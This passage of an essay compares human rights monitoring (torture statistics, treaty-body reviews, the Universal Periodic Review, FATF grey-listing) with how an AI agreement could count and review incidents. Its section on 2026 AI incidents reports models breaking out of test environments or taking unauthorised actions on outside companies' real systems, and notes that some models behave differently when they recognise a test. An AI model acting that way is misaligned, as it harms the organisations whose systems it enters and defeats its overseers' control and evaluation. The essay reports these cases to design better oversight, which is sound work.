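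Fariss seems to be right about the coding. In 2016 the Political Terror Scale team had its coders rescore about 200 reports from 2005 with the dates removed, and on average the new scores were no harsher than the originals. But the random-number test doesn't depend on who became stricter. It shows that the evidence for a worldwide improvement comes almost entirely from mass killing, and a government can stop mass killings while its police continue to beat suspects.

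The monitors have almost certainly become stricter, judging by the longer reports and the court's change of mind. It is less certain how much stricter they have become, because Fariss's estimate depends on torture having declined roughly in step with mass killing, and nobody has a good independent count of torture to check it against.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers test their models' hacking skills by having them attack practice targets. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

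Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, according to Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos. It found three cases in which its Claude models had got into outside organisations' real systems, the earliest in April. It published the cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and by September it was assessing four.

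Meta and Google have confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

In June, Anthropic had a clean public record, although at least one break-in had already happened. Its count rose from zero to three on 30 July because the company had searched its logs and published what it found. A developer that had ten such incidents but never looked for them, or found them and kept quiet, would still have a count of zero today.

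This is the same problem as with torture, but Fariss's correction wouldn't solve it here because monitoring differs between developers in the same year. The closest thing to his fixed point would be break-ins that the victims discover themselves, since those can come to light whether or not the developer searches. They would share the weakness that Cingranelli and Filippov found in the killing records, because a fall in attacks serious enough for victims to notice might be weak evidence about the smaller ones.

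So far developers have disclosed incidents even though the benefit of doing so is uncertain, and Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mocked the announcement as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Developers would find it much less attractive to publish incidents if an AI agreement penalised states or companies according to how many they reported.

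### Counting incidents without punishing disclosure

The human rights evidence suggests some ways for an AI agreement to avoid this, though applying them to AI is an inference.

An agreement would first need to require every large developer to search the same kinds of logs at the same intervals, and to treat failure to search as a violation. Otherwise, the easiest way for a developer to report zero violations would be not to look for them. The duty should cover ordinary use as well as tests, because some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

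Developers would also have to publish how much they searched. Anthropic's first three incidents came from 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A developer that found three in 10,000 runs would have the same count but a rate about fourteen times as high.

Even with such a duty, the first results would probably look bad. If every developer starts searching in the year an agreement takes effect, recorded incidents will jump, and critics may conclude that the agreement made things worse. AI developers can address this by keeping complete transcripts, which human rights monitors mostly can't do. A company that still has its 2026 logs in 2029 can search them with 2029's tools and compare the two years fairly. An agreement would need to require developers to keep these logs.

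The parties would also need a common definition of an incident, and the cases from 2026 differ. OpenAI's models broke out of isolation. In the incidents that Anthropic first reported, a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there.

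Only OpenAI's case clearly counts if an incident means escaping from a closed environment, but all the cases count if it means any unauthorised action on a real system. The parties would also have to decide whether a model that enters three companies' systems in one run has caused one incident or three. They will want to widen the definition as they learn more, as the European Court did with torture. For a few years after each change, developers could report counts under both the old and new definitions.

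Finally, someone has to estimate the detection rate. In the torture example, dividing 40 recorded cases by a detection rate of 40% gives an estimated total of 100, and dividing 48 by 60% gives 80, so the estimated total falls even though the recorded count rises. If an agreement judged developers on the estimated total, searching harder would no longer count against them.

One way to estimate the detection rate is to have two teams search the same logs separately. Suppose the developer finds 12 incidents and an outside team finds 10, including 6 that the developer also found. The developer's detection rate is then about 60%, which suggests a true total of about 20 incidents (12 ÷ 0.6). Ecologists use much the same method to estimate fish populations.

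The outside team would need a lot of access, but there is a partial precedent. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

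Two teams may both overlook the same subtle break-ins, though, which would make the estimate too low. Outsiders could instead plant fake incidents in the logs, without telling the developer's searchers which incidents are fake, and see how many they find. This works only if the fakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Either method gives a rough answer at best when there are very few incidents. If five occurred, a search that catches 60% on average could easily find two or four. Developers would therefore have to publish a range, which governments and journalists may find unsatisfying. Human rights monitors face a similar choice, and *Transparent calibration*, a piece that OpenGlobalRights published in April 2026, argues that communicating uncertainty isn't a weakness.

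## State reports and expert review

AI developers that publish counts of their own incidents are doing roughly what governments have done under human rights treaties since January 1970, when Niger sent the first state report to the UN's committee on racial discrimination. Under a torture treaty, a government reports on whether its own police torture people, and many researchers have dismissed this kind of self-reporting as a whitewash. Recent evidence suggests that it does some good, though mainly when a government reports several times.

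### One cycle under the torture convention

A government that ratifies the Convention against Torture must submit a first report within a year and another at least every four years. It reports to the Committee against Torture, ten experts whom the member states elect. Governments used to write these reports from scratch, and some filled them with long extracts from their own laws. Now the committee often sends a list of questions first, and the government's answers count as its report. In spring 2026 the committee adopted such lists for Spain, Switzerland, New Zealand and several other countries, according to OMCT, an international network of anti-torture groups.

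Before it meets the government, the committee receives shadow reports and private briefings from civil society groups. Representatives of 25 groups took part in this way at that session.

The government then sends a delegation to Geneva for two or three meetings of three hours each. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) describes these meetings. The committee members who lead on the country point out missing information, laws that conflict with the treaty and old recommendations on which they see no progress. In 1996 one of them told Uruguay's delegation that a two-year sentence for abuse of authority was "insufficient". In 2019 another suggested that Mexico use video recordings and GPS equipment to stop officials falsifying detention records. Delegates answer on the spot or promise a written answer later.

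The committee finishes by publishing its concluding observations, a list of criticisms and recommendations for that country. In spring 2026 it adopted them for Gabon, Italy, Pakistan and Tajikistan (UN Geneva, *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session after Adopting Concluding Observations*, 2026). Most lawyers think governments have no legal duty to follow the recommendations. Through the 1980s the treaty bodies couldn't issue concluding observations at all, because a Soviet-led group of members blocked any judgment on individual countries.

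Afterwards the committee asks the government what it has done. Jordan, Spain and Turkmenistan had replied by April 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations and Reprisals* (2026). The committee had reviewed Turkmenistan and five other countries in a session a year earlier (OMCT, 2025). Spain was already starting its next cycle.

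The members compare the government's account with what campaigners, other UN bodies and the US State Department have written. The procedure doesn't include visits to police stations, and the members have few means of checking the government's account themselves.

### Whether reviews reduce torture

Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, followed 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. Comparing parties only with one another avoids much of the bias from differences between countries that ratify and those that don't, but parties that report may also differ from those that don't. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, found that governments were more likely to report if their neighbours did and if they had a national human rights institution, an official body that monitors rights at home. Countries with such a body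 might well torture less even if they didn't report.

Researchers usually deal with this by controlling for the watchdog in a regression. But a review may persuade a government to set up a watchdog, which may then reduce torture. Controlling for the watchdog would then remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. If they leave it out, though, they credit reviews with differences that existed beforehand.

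Simmons and Creamer used a marginal structural model to account for differences in how likely countries were to be reviewed. For each country in each year, they estimated the probability of a review given the country's history up to then. The model gives more weight to countries that were reviewed when a review was unlikely, or that weren't reviewed when one was likely.

Suppose 100 countries have a watchdog and 80 of them are reviewed, while another 100 have no watchdog and only 20 are reviewed. Each reviewed country with a watchdog then counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 countries, and each reviewed country without one counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so each kind adds up to 100. Weighting the unreviewed countries in the same way also gives 100 of each kind. Watchdogs are now equally common among reviewed and unreviewed countries, so they can't explain why one group tortures less. Each year's weights depend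 only on earlier events, so a watchdog that a government sets up after a review still counts as part of that review's effect.

A single review was associated with an improvement of about 0.149 on Fariss's scale of respect for people's physical safety, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review cycle was associated with an improvement of about 0.234.

The imaginary country used earlier to explain Fariss's model gives some idea of what those numbers mean. With θ at 0.5 and the stricter threshold of 1, it had a 62% chance of a score meaning "frequent torture". Adding 0.234 to θ would lower that to 57%. Three cycles, if each added the same amount, would lower it to 45% and take about twelve years on the official timetable.

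Weighting can balance only what the researchers have measured. Suppose that having a justice minister who wants reform raises a country's score by 0.5, with or without a review. Such ministers would have to be 47 percentage points more common in the countries that went through another review to account for the whole 0.234. That would be a very large hidden difference, but several smaller ones could add up to the same effect.

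A country's count of past reviews can only go up, and Fariss's scores rose over the same decades, so the two could be correlated even if reviews had no effect. Chilton and Posner had the same concern about ratification, and here too the reliability of the estimate depends on how well the model removes the worldwide trend.

The same researchers found a similar result for another treaty. In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2018) used the history of reports to the committee on discrimination against women and found that reporting had a significant positive effect on women's rights. The second treaty strengthens the evidence, but a mistake in the shared approach could affect both results, so it would help if other researchers tested the effect independently.

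On balance, repeated reviews probably do improve conduct somewhat. A single review may well do nothing.

### Late reports and evasive ones

Many governments don't take part properly. These are the figures for the torture convention:

| Date | Parties | First report overdue | Later report overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 147 | 30 | 122 |
| April 2021 | 171 | 28 | 40 |
| 2024 | not given | 28 | 49 |

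The 2011 figures come from Creamer and Simmons, and the later ones from the annual reports of the UN Committee against Torture for 2021 and 2024. At the end of 2017, 25 of 162 parties had never filed a first report. So the number of governments that have never reported has hardly changed in more than a decade, although the treaty has gained members.

The apparent improvement from 122 to 40 may partly come from a difference in counting. The 2011 figure includes governments that had missed the treaty's deadline with the committee's permission, and the committee's own later totals may leave these out.

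Some states report many years late. In August 2025, the UN Committee against Torture was still waiting for first reports from the Dominican Republic, due in February 2013, and the Comoros, due in June 2018. In 2025, Uganda submitted reports to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination that had been due in 2005. The torture committee's rules let it review a country without a report, using information from other sources, so failing to report doesn't fully protect a government from review.

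Governments that do report may not say much. Creamer and Simmons read every report to the torture committee and scored each one on how openly the government admitted shortcomings and what it said it was doing about them. Democracies scored higher, and new democracies scored higher still. But they found no sign that dictatorships, or governments with poor records, systematically avoid reporting. A dictatorship can file a report on time that lists its laws against torture but leaves out what happens in its prisons.

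A government therefore gets a high score by admitting that it falls short. Ranking countries by the failures they admit would punish candour, as would ranking AI developers by the incidents they disclose. The scores also don't measure accuracy, because the researchers could not tell whether the governments' reports were true.

### The lost sessions of 2025 and 2026

Because the UN has been running out of cash, the committees have lost much of their meeting time. A 40% cut in 2025 led to roughly 30% fewer reviews, according to *HRC63* (2026), a report by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) on a joint appeal from 185 organisations. In 2026 the UN again cancelled about 40% of meeting time, which postponed 51 country reviews and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints.

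Those 2026 figures come from ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), which also reports what the committees' chairs told the General Assembly that autumn. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, lost a session for the second year running. The committee on women's rights held only eight country dialogues and had 31 reports waiting. Clearing the backlog across all the treaty bodies would take almost four years, up from two in 2023, and the gap between reviews of the same country could reach 14 years.

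OMCT reported that the torture committee ended its last session of 2025 unable to say when it would next meet or which countries it would review. The committee met again in spring 2026 and in late November, but it reviewed only four countries in the spring, down from six a year earlier. With two sessions a year, reviewing each of its roughly 170 parties once would take about 14 years at six countries a session and more than 20 years at four.

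If reviews work by repetition, lengthening the gap between them is close to the worst way to cut them. A government that expects to face the same experts in four years has some reason to act on their advice. If the next review is 14 years away, most of the officials who made the promises will have left by then.

ISHR says the resolution that governments were due to adopt in November only repeated commitments from two years earlier. Some of those governments may not mind the delays.

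### What governments and companies report about AI

Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, each party would send its first report and later periodic reports to a conference of the parties. The conference is made up of government representatives and would also decide what the reports should contain. The convention has no expert body like the torture committee, so unless the parties create one, government representatives will be reading other governments' reports.

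Companies already report under the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of rich democracies agreed in 2023. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle security, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

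A common questionnaire lets readers compare companies' answers. But no committee calls the companies in to explain a vague answer, and none publishes a list of what they should fix. The UN tried something similar. In 1956 one of its councils asked every member for a report on human rights every three years, though no treaty required one. Half of them replied in the first round and over 80% in the second, but governments reviewed the reports only superficially. In the 1960s the reports went to a sub-commission that, John Humphrey complained, generally failed to read them.

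Outside researchers have had to review what AI companies report. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, using only what the companies had disclosed. On average, the companies earned a little over half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on securing model weights.

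A zero here means only that the public had no way to tell whether a company protected its weights. The company may have good security and not disclose it, which might even be sensible. But it is a fairly serious failing in a public promise that the public can't tell whether it was kept.

Companies have not clearly become more open with practice either. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile from what developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, so some of the drop may come from a stricter standard, as with the torture reports. Still, the scores don't show the slow improvement that Creamer and Simmons found in state reports.

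The difference may be that governments under the torture convention have a legal duty to report and must face questions about their reports. This explanation rests on a loose comparison, and competition is another possible cause, because a developer that describes its training data may help its rivals. It may also attract lawsuits.

### Why repeated reviews might help, and whether they would with AI

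Creamer and Simmons suggest four ways in which reviews could improve conduct: elite socialization, learning, domestic mobilization and law development. They looked for signs that each was possible but did not test whether any of them caused the improvement. Applying them to AI agreements therefore means guessing both that they work for human rights treaties and that they would also work for AI.

Elite socialization means that officials who keep preparing reports and answering experts gradually adopt the experts' standards. Creamer and Simmons support this by showing that reports under four treaties generally became more candid and more responsive to earlier criticism. Another possible explanation is that officials only learned what committees like to read.

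Officials might come to take it for granted that AI developers test models before releasing them. But disapproval works best on people who want to belong, and a government that thinks its rival is about to overtake it will care less about a committee's disapproval of its delegates. Those delegates may also have little control over the companies and armed forces that make the decisions. Socialization might help with rules on how police or welfare offices use AI, but it probably wouldn't stop a government that badly wanted to train a forbidden model.

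Learning looks more promising, though governments may not listen. Committee members pass on what has worked elsewhere, such as prosecuting human traffickers under money-laundering laws, which Argentina had begun to do. Of 26 current and former committee members who answered a survey, 70% agreed that reporting had taught the members themselves about common failings and good practice. But Jasper Krommendijk interviewed officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, and found them mostly unwilling to learn from the committees.

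Reporting also makes governments collect information. In 1990 fewer than 10% of reports to the Human Rights Committee contained relevant statistics, and the share rose a good deal between about 1995 and 2005. Many governments today would struggle to say how many large data centres they have, who uses them and for what. If they had to report this every year under an AI agreement, officials would have to collect the information.

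A US law on minerals shows how this can happen with companies. It required firms to disclose each year whether certain minerals in their products came from mines in the Congo that armed groups controlled. The first reports were nearly useless, as most firms said they couldn't tell. But some began tracing their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free. Early AI reports could be just as bad and still lead companies to start keeping records they don't keep now. Secrecy would limit what others could learn from the reports, since a developer won't publish a safety method that reveals how its best model works.

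Simmons and Creamer favour domestic mobilization as the explanation for how reviews affect torture. Activists, journalists and members of parliament use what the committee said against their government. In Latin America, local newspapers ran more stories about the torture and women's rights treaties in the year of a review, and coverage stayed above its earlier level in the year after. Many of the articles criticised the government.

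Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America partly because it has fairly democratic institutions, active campaigners and some press freedom. We can infer little from their evidence about China, where newspapers can't easily campaign against the government. Under an agreement between the United States and China, an unfavourable review could cause a row in Congress but pass almost unnoticed in Beijing. American officials would soon see that candour was hurting them more than it hurt China, and might stop being candid. State reporting and expert review should work better among democracies, if enough people come to care about the results.

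The committees' observations also help develop the law, though this effect is slower and less visible. Judges use them to decide what a treaty means. In a 2012 case about Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited 22 observations to help settle how far the right to life protects an embryo. In another case, after 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the court ordered Honduras to change its law on unlawful association, as three of the committees had recommended.

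AI agreements need this kind of work because their terms are vague. Experts who could question the American and Chinese governments every year would soon ask whether the understanding between Trump and Xi covers "any" military decisions or only "major" ones, what counts as major, and what the human has to do. Over time the answers could become a definition. Courts could use such definitions in cases about companies and civil agencies, but they rarely rule on secret military programmes, so the governments themselves would have to accept the definitions for those programmes.

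### Four years is too long

In November 2026 METR reported that AI time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, four years would bring a little over 13 doublings, multiplying the time horizon by about 10,000.

| Time between reports | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
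|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 4 years | 13.3 | 10,000 times |

The bottom row is not a forecast. The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and 10,000 times that is more than a century of full-time work, which is hard to define as a task. Progress may slow, but even at half the present speed, task length would grow a hundredfold in four years. A government would then be answering questions about a different kind of technology from the one its companies were building.

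The need for repeated reviews makes this worse, because the torture results suggest that a single review achieves very little. Three cycles at four-year intervals would take until 2038, and an AI agreement that relied on such gradual progress would probably have its effect too late to matter.

More frequent reports would help, but even annual ones would leave room for a tenfold increase, so it would make sense to tie some reports to events instead of dates. An agreement could require a government to report before a company in its territory starts a training run above an agreed size, and again before the company uses or releases the model. Delegates drafting the racial discrimination treaty in 1965 saw the same weakness in periodic reports. One record of the debate describes them as useful but not enough, because they didn't allow anyone to step in when a violation was taking place.

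More reports would require more reviewers, and the UN can't currently afford to review even one report per country every four years. But few countries have very large AI projects, so a standing group of experts could follow perhaps a dozen countries closely and ask the others for a short annual declaration. The group's budget should not depend on a yearly decision by the governments it questions. Otherwise they could underfund it, as they have underfunded the treaty bodies, whether on purpose or not.

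### What to ask for in an AI report

The most useful reports would contain claims that someone could later prove wrong. For example, a government could state that companies in its territory carried out six training runs above 10²⁵ operations last year, and give the month, location and approximate compute of each. That would be much more useful than "We are committed to the safe development of AI", which gives readers nothing to check.

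To fill in such a form, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as one run, for instance whether a company that stops training a model and resumes three months later has done one run or two. Officials would have to learn how to collect the figures, and readers could compare them with the following year's. If a journalist then found a large data centre missing from the list, the other parties could ask about it by name.

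But a state's declaration of six training runs doesn't prove that there wasn't a seventh. Experts in Geneva could question its delegation for nine hours and still not find out, particularly if the delegates didn't know either. Reporting is therefore enough only where the parties can accept some undetected cheating, or where others would see the violation anyway.

Governments already seem to accept that self-reports about weapons sometimes need checking. Creamer and Simmons cite a count by Jane Vaynman in which 85 of 227 arms control agreements had nothing more intrusive than self-reporting. But they note that when the stakes are high, governments often add inspections or other checks. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and report each year on destroying them. Inspectors then visit the sites, and any member can ask for an inspection of another's facilities. The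 declaration gives inspectors a list of places to start and numbers to check.

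## The Universal Periodic Review: states judging one another

In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2007, governments criticise one another. The experts on a treaty body can also criticise any government they review, but they have no embassies or aid budgets behind them. Until 2025 all 193 UN members had taken part, although Israel once came ten months late. The United States then stayed away in November 2025 and again in November 2026.

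### How a review works

Each country is reviewed about every four and a half years. Shah and Sivakumaran (2024), in *Complementing UN Human Rights Efforts Through Universal Periodic Review*, describe the three documents that the reviewers start from. The government writes a national report. The UN human rights office compiles existing findings from treaty bodies and other parts of the UN in a second document, and summarises submissions from civil society groups and other outsiders in a third.

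The government then sends a delegation to Geneva for a review that lasts three and a half hours. The delegates get 70 minutes to present their government's record and answer questions, and the other governments share the remaining 140. If a hundred of them want to speak, each has 84 seconds, which is enough to praise one thing, criticise another and make a couple of recommendations.

Afterwards the government either accepts each recommendation or "notes" it, which is a polite way of declining. Some answers fall in between. In 2015 Bolivia urged the United States to ensure the right to water, in line with a General Assembly resolution. The US government supported this in part but said it did not regard the resolution as legally binding. The next review looks at what the government has done about the recommendations it accepted. The government can send a mid-term report before then, but doesn't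 have to.

*The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review*, by Shah and Sivakumaran, traces how diplomats negotiated the standards for the review. The diplomats settled on the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties each country had joined and its own voluntary pledges, and agreed to take the laws of war into account. Although the Universal Declaration isn't a binding treaty, only one state worried that it was too general. Liechtenstein argued for including it because reviewers could then raise the whole range of rights, even if a country had joined few treaties.

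This is an encouraging precedent for AI, which has hardly any binding law to review anyone against. Governments may agree to answer questions about principles they would refuse to sign as a treaty.

### What happens to the recommendations

Governments made 57,685 recommendations in the first two rounds of reviews, or about 150 for each country in each round. The best-known attempt to find out what became of them is *Beyond promises* (2014), by UPR Info, a Geneva group that tracks the reviews. The group asked governments, campaigners, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had happened two and a half years after each country's first review.

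UPR Info received comments on 11,527 recommendations to 165 countries. Governments had fully carried out 18% of these and partly carried out 30%, so 48% had "triggered action", in the group's phrase. That share was 55% for recommendations governments had accepted and 19% for those they had only noted.

Those figures can't show that the review caused the action, because UPR Info had no comparison group. Suppose a government receives 100 recommendations, 40 of which cover things it already plans to do. It accepts those 40 and 30 others that sound harmless, and notes the rest. If it then carries out its plans and ignores everything else, 57% of the accepted recommendations will appear to have triggered action even though the review changed nothing.

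Some of UPR Info's success stories could have happened this way. In May 2011, Sierra Leone received a recommendation to ratify two conventions on child labour, and it ratified both the following month. Few governments can ratify that fast unless the process is already well advanced. In 2009, China declined recommendations to reduce the number of crimes punishable by death, then cut the list from 68 to 55 in 2011. Foreign criticism may have helped, but so may a debate among Chinese lawyers that was unrelated to the review.

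Many recommendations are also easy to satisfy. Edward McMahon, who helped build UPR Info's database, sorted recommendations into five categories by how much effort they demanded. One category covers requests to continue what a government is already doing, which require no change.

UPR Info asked about 20,452 recommendations and received no answer on 8,925 of them. If none of those led to action, the share of all recommendations that did was about 27%. If all of them did, along with the few that UPR Info couldn't classify, the share was about 73%. UPR Info suspected that its figure was too low, because much of the information came from campaigners, who tend to be hard on governments, and because governments still had two years left to act. It may be right, but a higher figure wouldn't show why governments acted.

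Later research has mostly examined what governments recommend and accept, so the evidence that the UPR improves conduct remains much weaker than the evidence for repeated reviews by the torture committee. The UPR's effect is hard to measure partly because every country is reviewed, which leaves no unreviewed countries for comparison. However, the Council set the order of the first round partly by lot, so some countries were reviewed in 2008 and others not until 2011 for reasons unrelated to their records. Comparing the two groups in 2010 would be a much fairer test than counting recommendations, though it could detect only an effect that appeared within two or three years.

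### Friends, rivals and criticism

A government that criticises an ally risks annoying a country it needs, while criticising an enemy carries almost no risk and may please voters at home. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shame*, tested whether these incentives affect the UPR. They examined more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two rounds and four kinds of tie between the countries involved: similar foreign policies, formal alliances, arms sales and aid.

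Governments gave their partners less severe recommendations on average. But when partners did criticise, the reviewed government accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from countries with weaker ties. If the recommendations compared had not been so similar, partners might have seemed more persuasive only because they asked for less.

One explanation is that criticism from a friend is more believable because the friend has something to lose by making it. Another is that friends talk beforehand. A British diplomat could ask an American colleague which recommendations the United States would accept and then make those, so their acceptance would reflect preparation more than influence. Either way, the most common criticism is the kind that governments find easiest to dismiss. An article in UChicago News draws the same conclusion about shaming in general and argues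 that leaders who want results have to put their own alliances at some risk.

Money can also make states more lenient reviewers. In reviews of China, Chinese development finance seems to have this effect mainly on countries that are politically neither close to Beijing nor far from it. Close countries are lenient anyway, and distant ones stay critical even when they take the money. North Korea also takes part in the reviews, and whom it praises or attacks depends mainly on how close the other government is to its own.

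The reviews still have value. In *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019), Valentina Carraro compared the UPR with the treaty bodies, which are committees of experts, using interviews and a survey of people involved in them. They generally thought the UPR was better at pressuring governments and the treaty bodies were better at giving an accurate picture. That seems plausible, because a government can dismiss an expert's opinion more easily than a complaint from a country that buys its exports. But these are participants' impressions, and diplomats who have spent years on a procedure may overrate it.

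Pressure may not improve conduct, either. *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview with Terman published by the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes shaming as often counterproductive. The UPR data can't show whether this is true, because they record how governments respond, not how they behave afterwards.

Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and examines how governments behaved after public criticism by UN bodies, Amnesty International and the Western news media. Governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, which sometimes increased. One possible reason is that a government that gives in on elections may then use violence to win them. Some governments also can't control their own police.

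Her results, like most in this research, are hard to interpret because critics tend to speak up when a country is getting worse. Some of the later violence would probably have happened anyway. Publicity also brings in more monitors, who find more abuse. We therefore can't safely conclude that shaming causes torture, but her results offer little evidence that shaming stops it.

### The United States stays away

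Attending the UPR places very little burden on a government. Its delegates can spend their 70 minutes on its achievements and then decline any recommendation they dislike. Staying away used to be embarrassing because everyone else went. Governments seem to have attended because of that habit more than because of any penalty. Even President Trump's first administration, which left the Human Rights Council, kept taking part in the UPR, as the campaign group C-Fam noted.

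The habit had already survived one missed review. Israel had broken off relations with the Council and did not appear for its review in early 2013. According to NDTV's *US Fails To Appear For Its Mandatory UN Human Rights Review*, it went through a postponed one ten months later. Western governments had pressed it to return, and it soon gained a place it had long wanted in their regional group in Geneva.

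The American case has gone differently. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States stopped contributing to other countries' reviews. In August it announced that it would boycott its own, and it sent no national report. On 7 November 2025 the Council's president, Jürg Lauber, noted that the American delegation was absent. The Council then adopted a decision regretting the absence, asked Lauber to urge the United States to return, and moved the review to 2026. According to the United Nations' recording, *Organizational meeting on a decision on non-cooperation of a State under review* (2025), this took less than ten minutes. China's representative complained of a "lack of respect" for the review.

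The United States again did not attend on the new date, 10 November 2026. The Council adopted another decision without a vote, this time about "continued non-cooperation", and postponed the review until January, according to Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026). A State Department spokesperson called the Council "irredeemable" and accused it of failing to condemn the worst violators. CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reported that the United States also argued that taking part would imply support for the Council.

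The complaint about selective criticism has some basis, since governments go easier on their allies. But that bias also protects the United States, which has more allies than most countries.

Campaigners wanted a stronger response. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called for consequences, and ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) called for tighter scrutiny of the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies asked the UN human rights chief to present an update on rights there early in 2027. The Council's rules allow it to "address" persistent non-cooperation, but don't define the term or set a penalty.

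The Council also treats the presence of the reviewed country as essential, so a country can prevent a review by keeping its diplomats at home. *UN: Human Rights Council regrets US no-show* (Raja, 2025) reported that when the United States did not attend its review in November 2025, the Council had two of the three documents about the country and lacked only the government's own report. Other governments could have discussed the two documents they had, as the torture committee can when a government sends no report.

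Other countries may notice that the United States has stopped cooperating with the UPR. Nicaragua presented its report and heard recommendations, but then stopped cooperating and missed the meeting that should have adopted the outcome. The Council has postponed that meeting three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026). It is too early to say that the UPR is falling apart, since only two of 193 countries are not cooperating. But when Israel stayed away, it had powerful friends who wanted it back and had something to offer it. It is hard to think of a government that could bring the United States back in the same way.

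### What peer review could do for AI

No peer review of advanced AI exists yet, so these predictions are inferences from the UPR. The closest equivalent may be the reporting between governments under the Council of Europe's AI convention, if it enters into force. Many of the signatories are close partners, so Terman and Voeten's results suggest they would be gentle with one another and accept a fair share of the criticism they received.

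Such reviews could spread good practice where governments broadly agree on the aim. UPR Info found the highest rates of action on HIV/AIDS, human trafficking and disability, and the lowest on freedom of movement, land rights and the death penalty. In AI, the easy subjects might include reporting incidents, or testing a system before hospitals use it. A country without a reporting scheme can copy another country's. Limiting training is more like abolishing the death penalty, because a government that rejects it usually knows how to comply but doesn't want to.

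Peer review could also give rivals a reason to meet regularly. China and the United States have questioned each other in the UPR when they agreed on little else. The standing dialogue on AI that they announced in September 2026 could partly serve this purpose, but in it neither government has to answer questions from anyone else.

If the United States and China reviewed only each other, nearly every criticism would come from a rival, and governments tend to reject criticism from rivals. Including countries that each side trusts would help. The US government might listen to a British concern about an American company's testing, particularly since the British AI Security Institute tests American models. China would need reviewers it had chosen for the same reason. But governments that want chips or data centres from either country would be under pressure to criticise it less, much as Chinese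 finance seems to have softened some reviews of China.

Peer review can't uncover secrets. The three UPR documents contain what a government admits, what UN bodies already know and what outsiders have found out. A hidden training run might appear in none of them. Rival governments spy on each other's AI programmes, so a reviewing state might know about the run from its intelligence services. It would then have to choose between raising the matter and protecting its source.

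An absence like the American one would also do far more damage to an AI agreement. The UPR can lose one country and still review 192, but an AI review without the United States or China would miss much of what it was meant to examine. An agreement should therefore let reviewers proceed when a government doesn't take part, using chip sales, satellite images and any other evidence they have. The review should probably also not be run by any organisation that a major AI power already rejects. Washington objected to the Human Rights Council as a whole, so an AI review run by the Council would face the same objection.

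### When a bad review costs money

Many countries fear one peer review, run by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its role later expanded to include the financing of terrorism. Its evaluators, mostly officials from other countries, spend about two weeks in the country under review, questioning ministries, police and banks. They grade both the country's laws and how well those laws work in practice.

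A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. A much shorter "black list" includes North Korea and Iran, and the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against those two.

Much of the harm from grey-listing comes from banks, which check customers from a listed country more closely, charge them more or stop serving them because they fear trouble with their own regulators. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems that put investors off, so the true effect may be smaller. But Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others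 to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard, which suggests that governments take the threat seriously.

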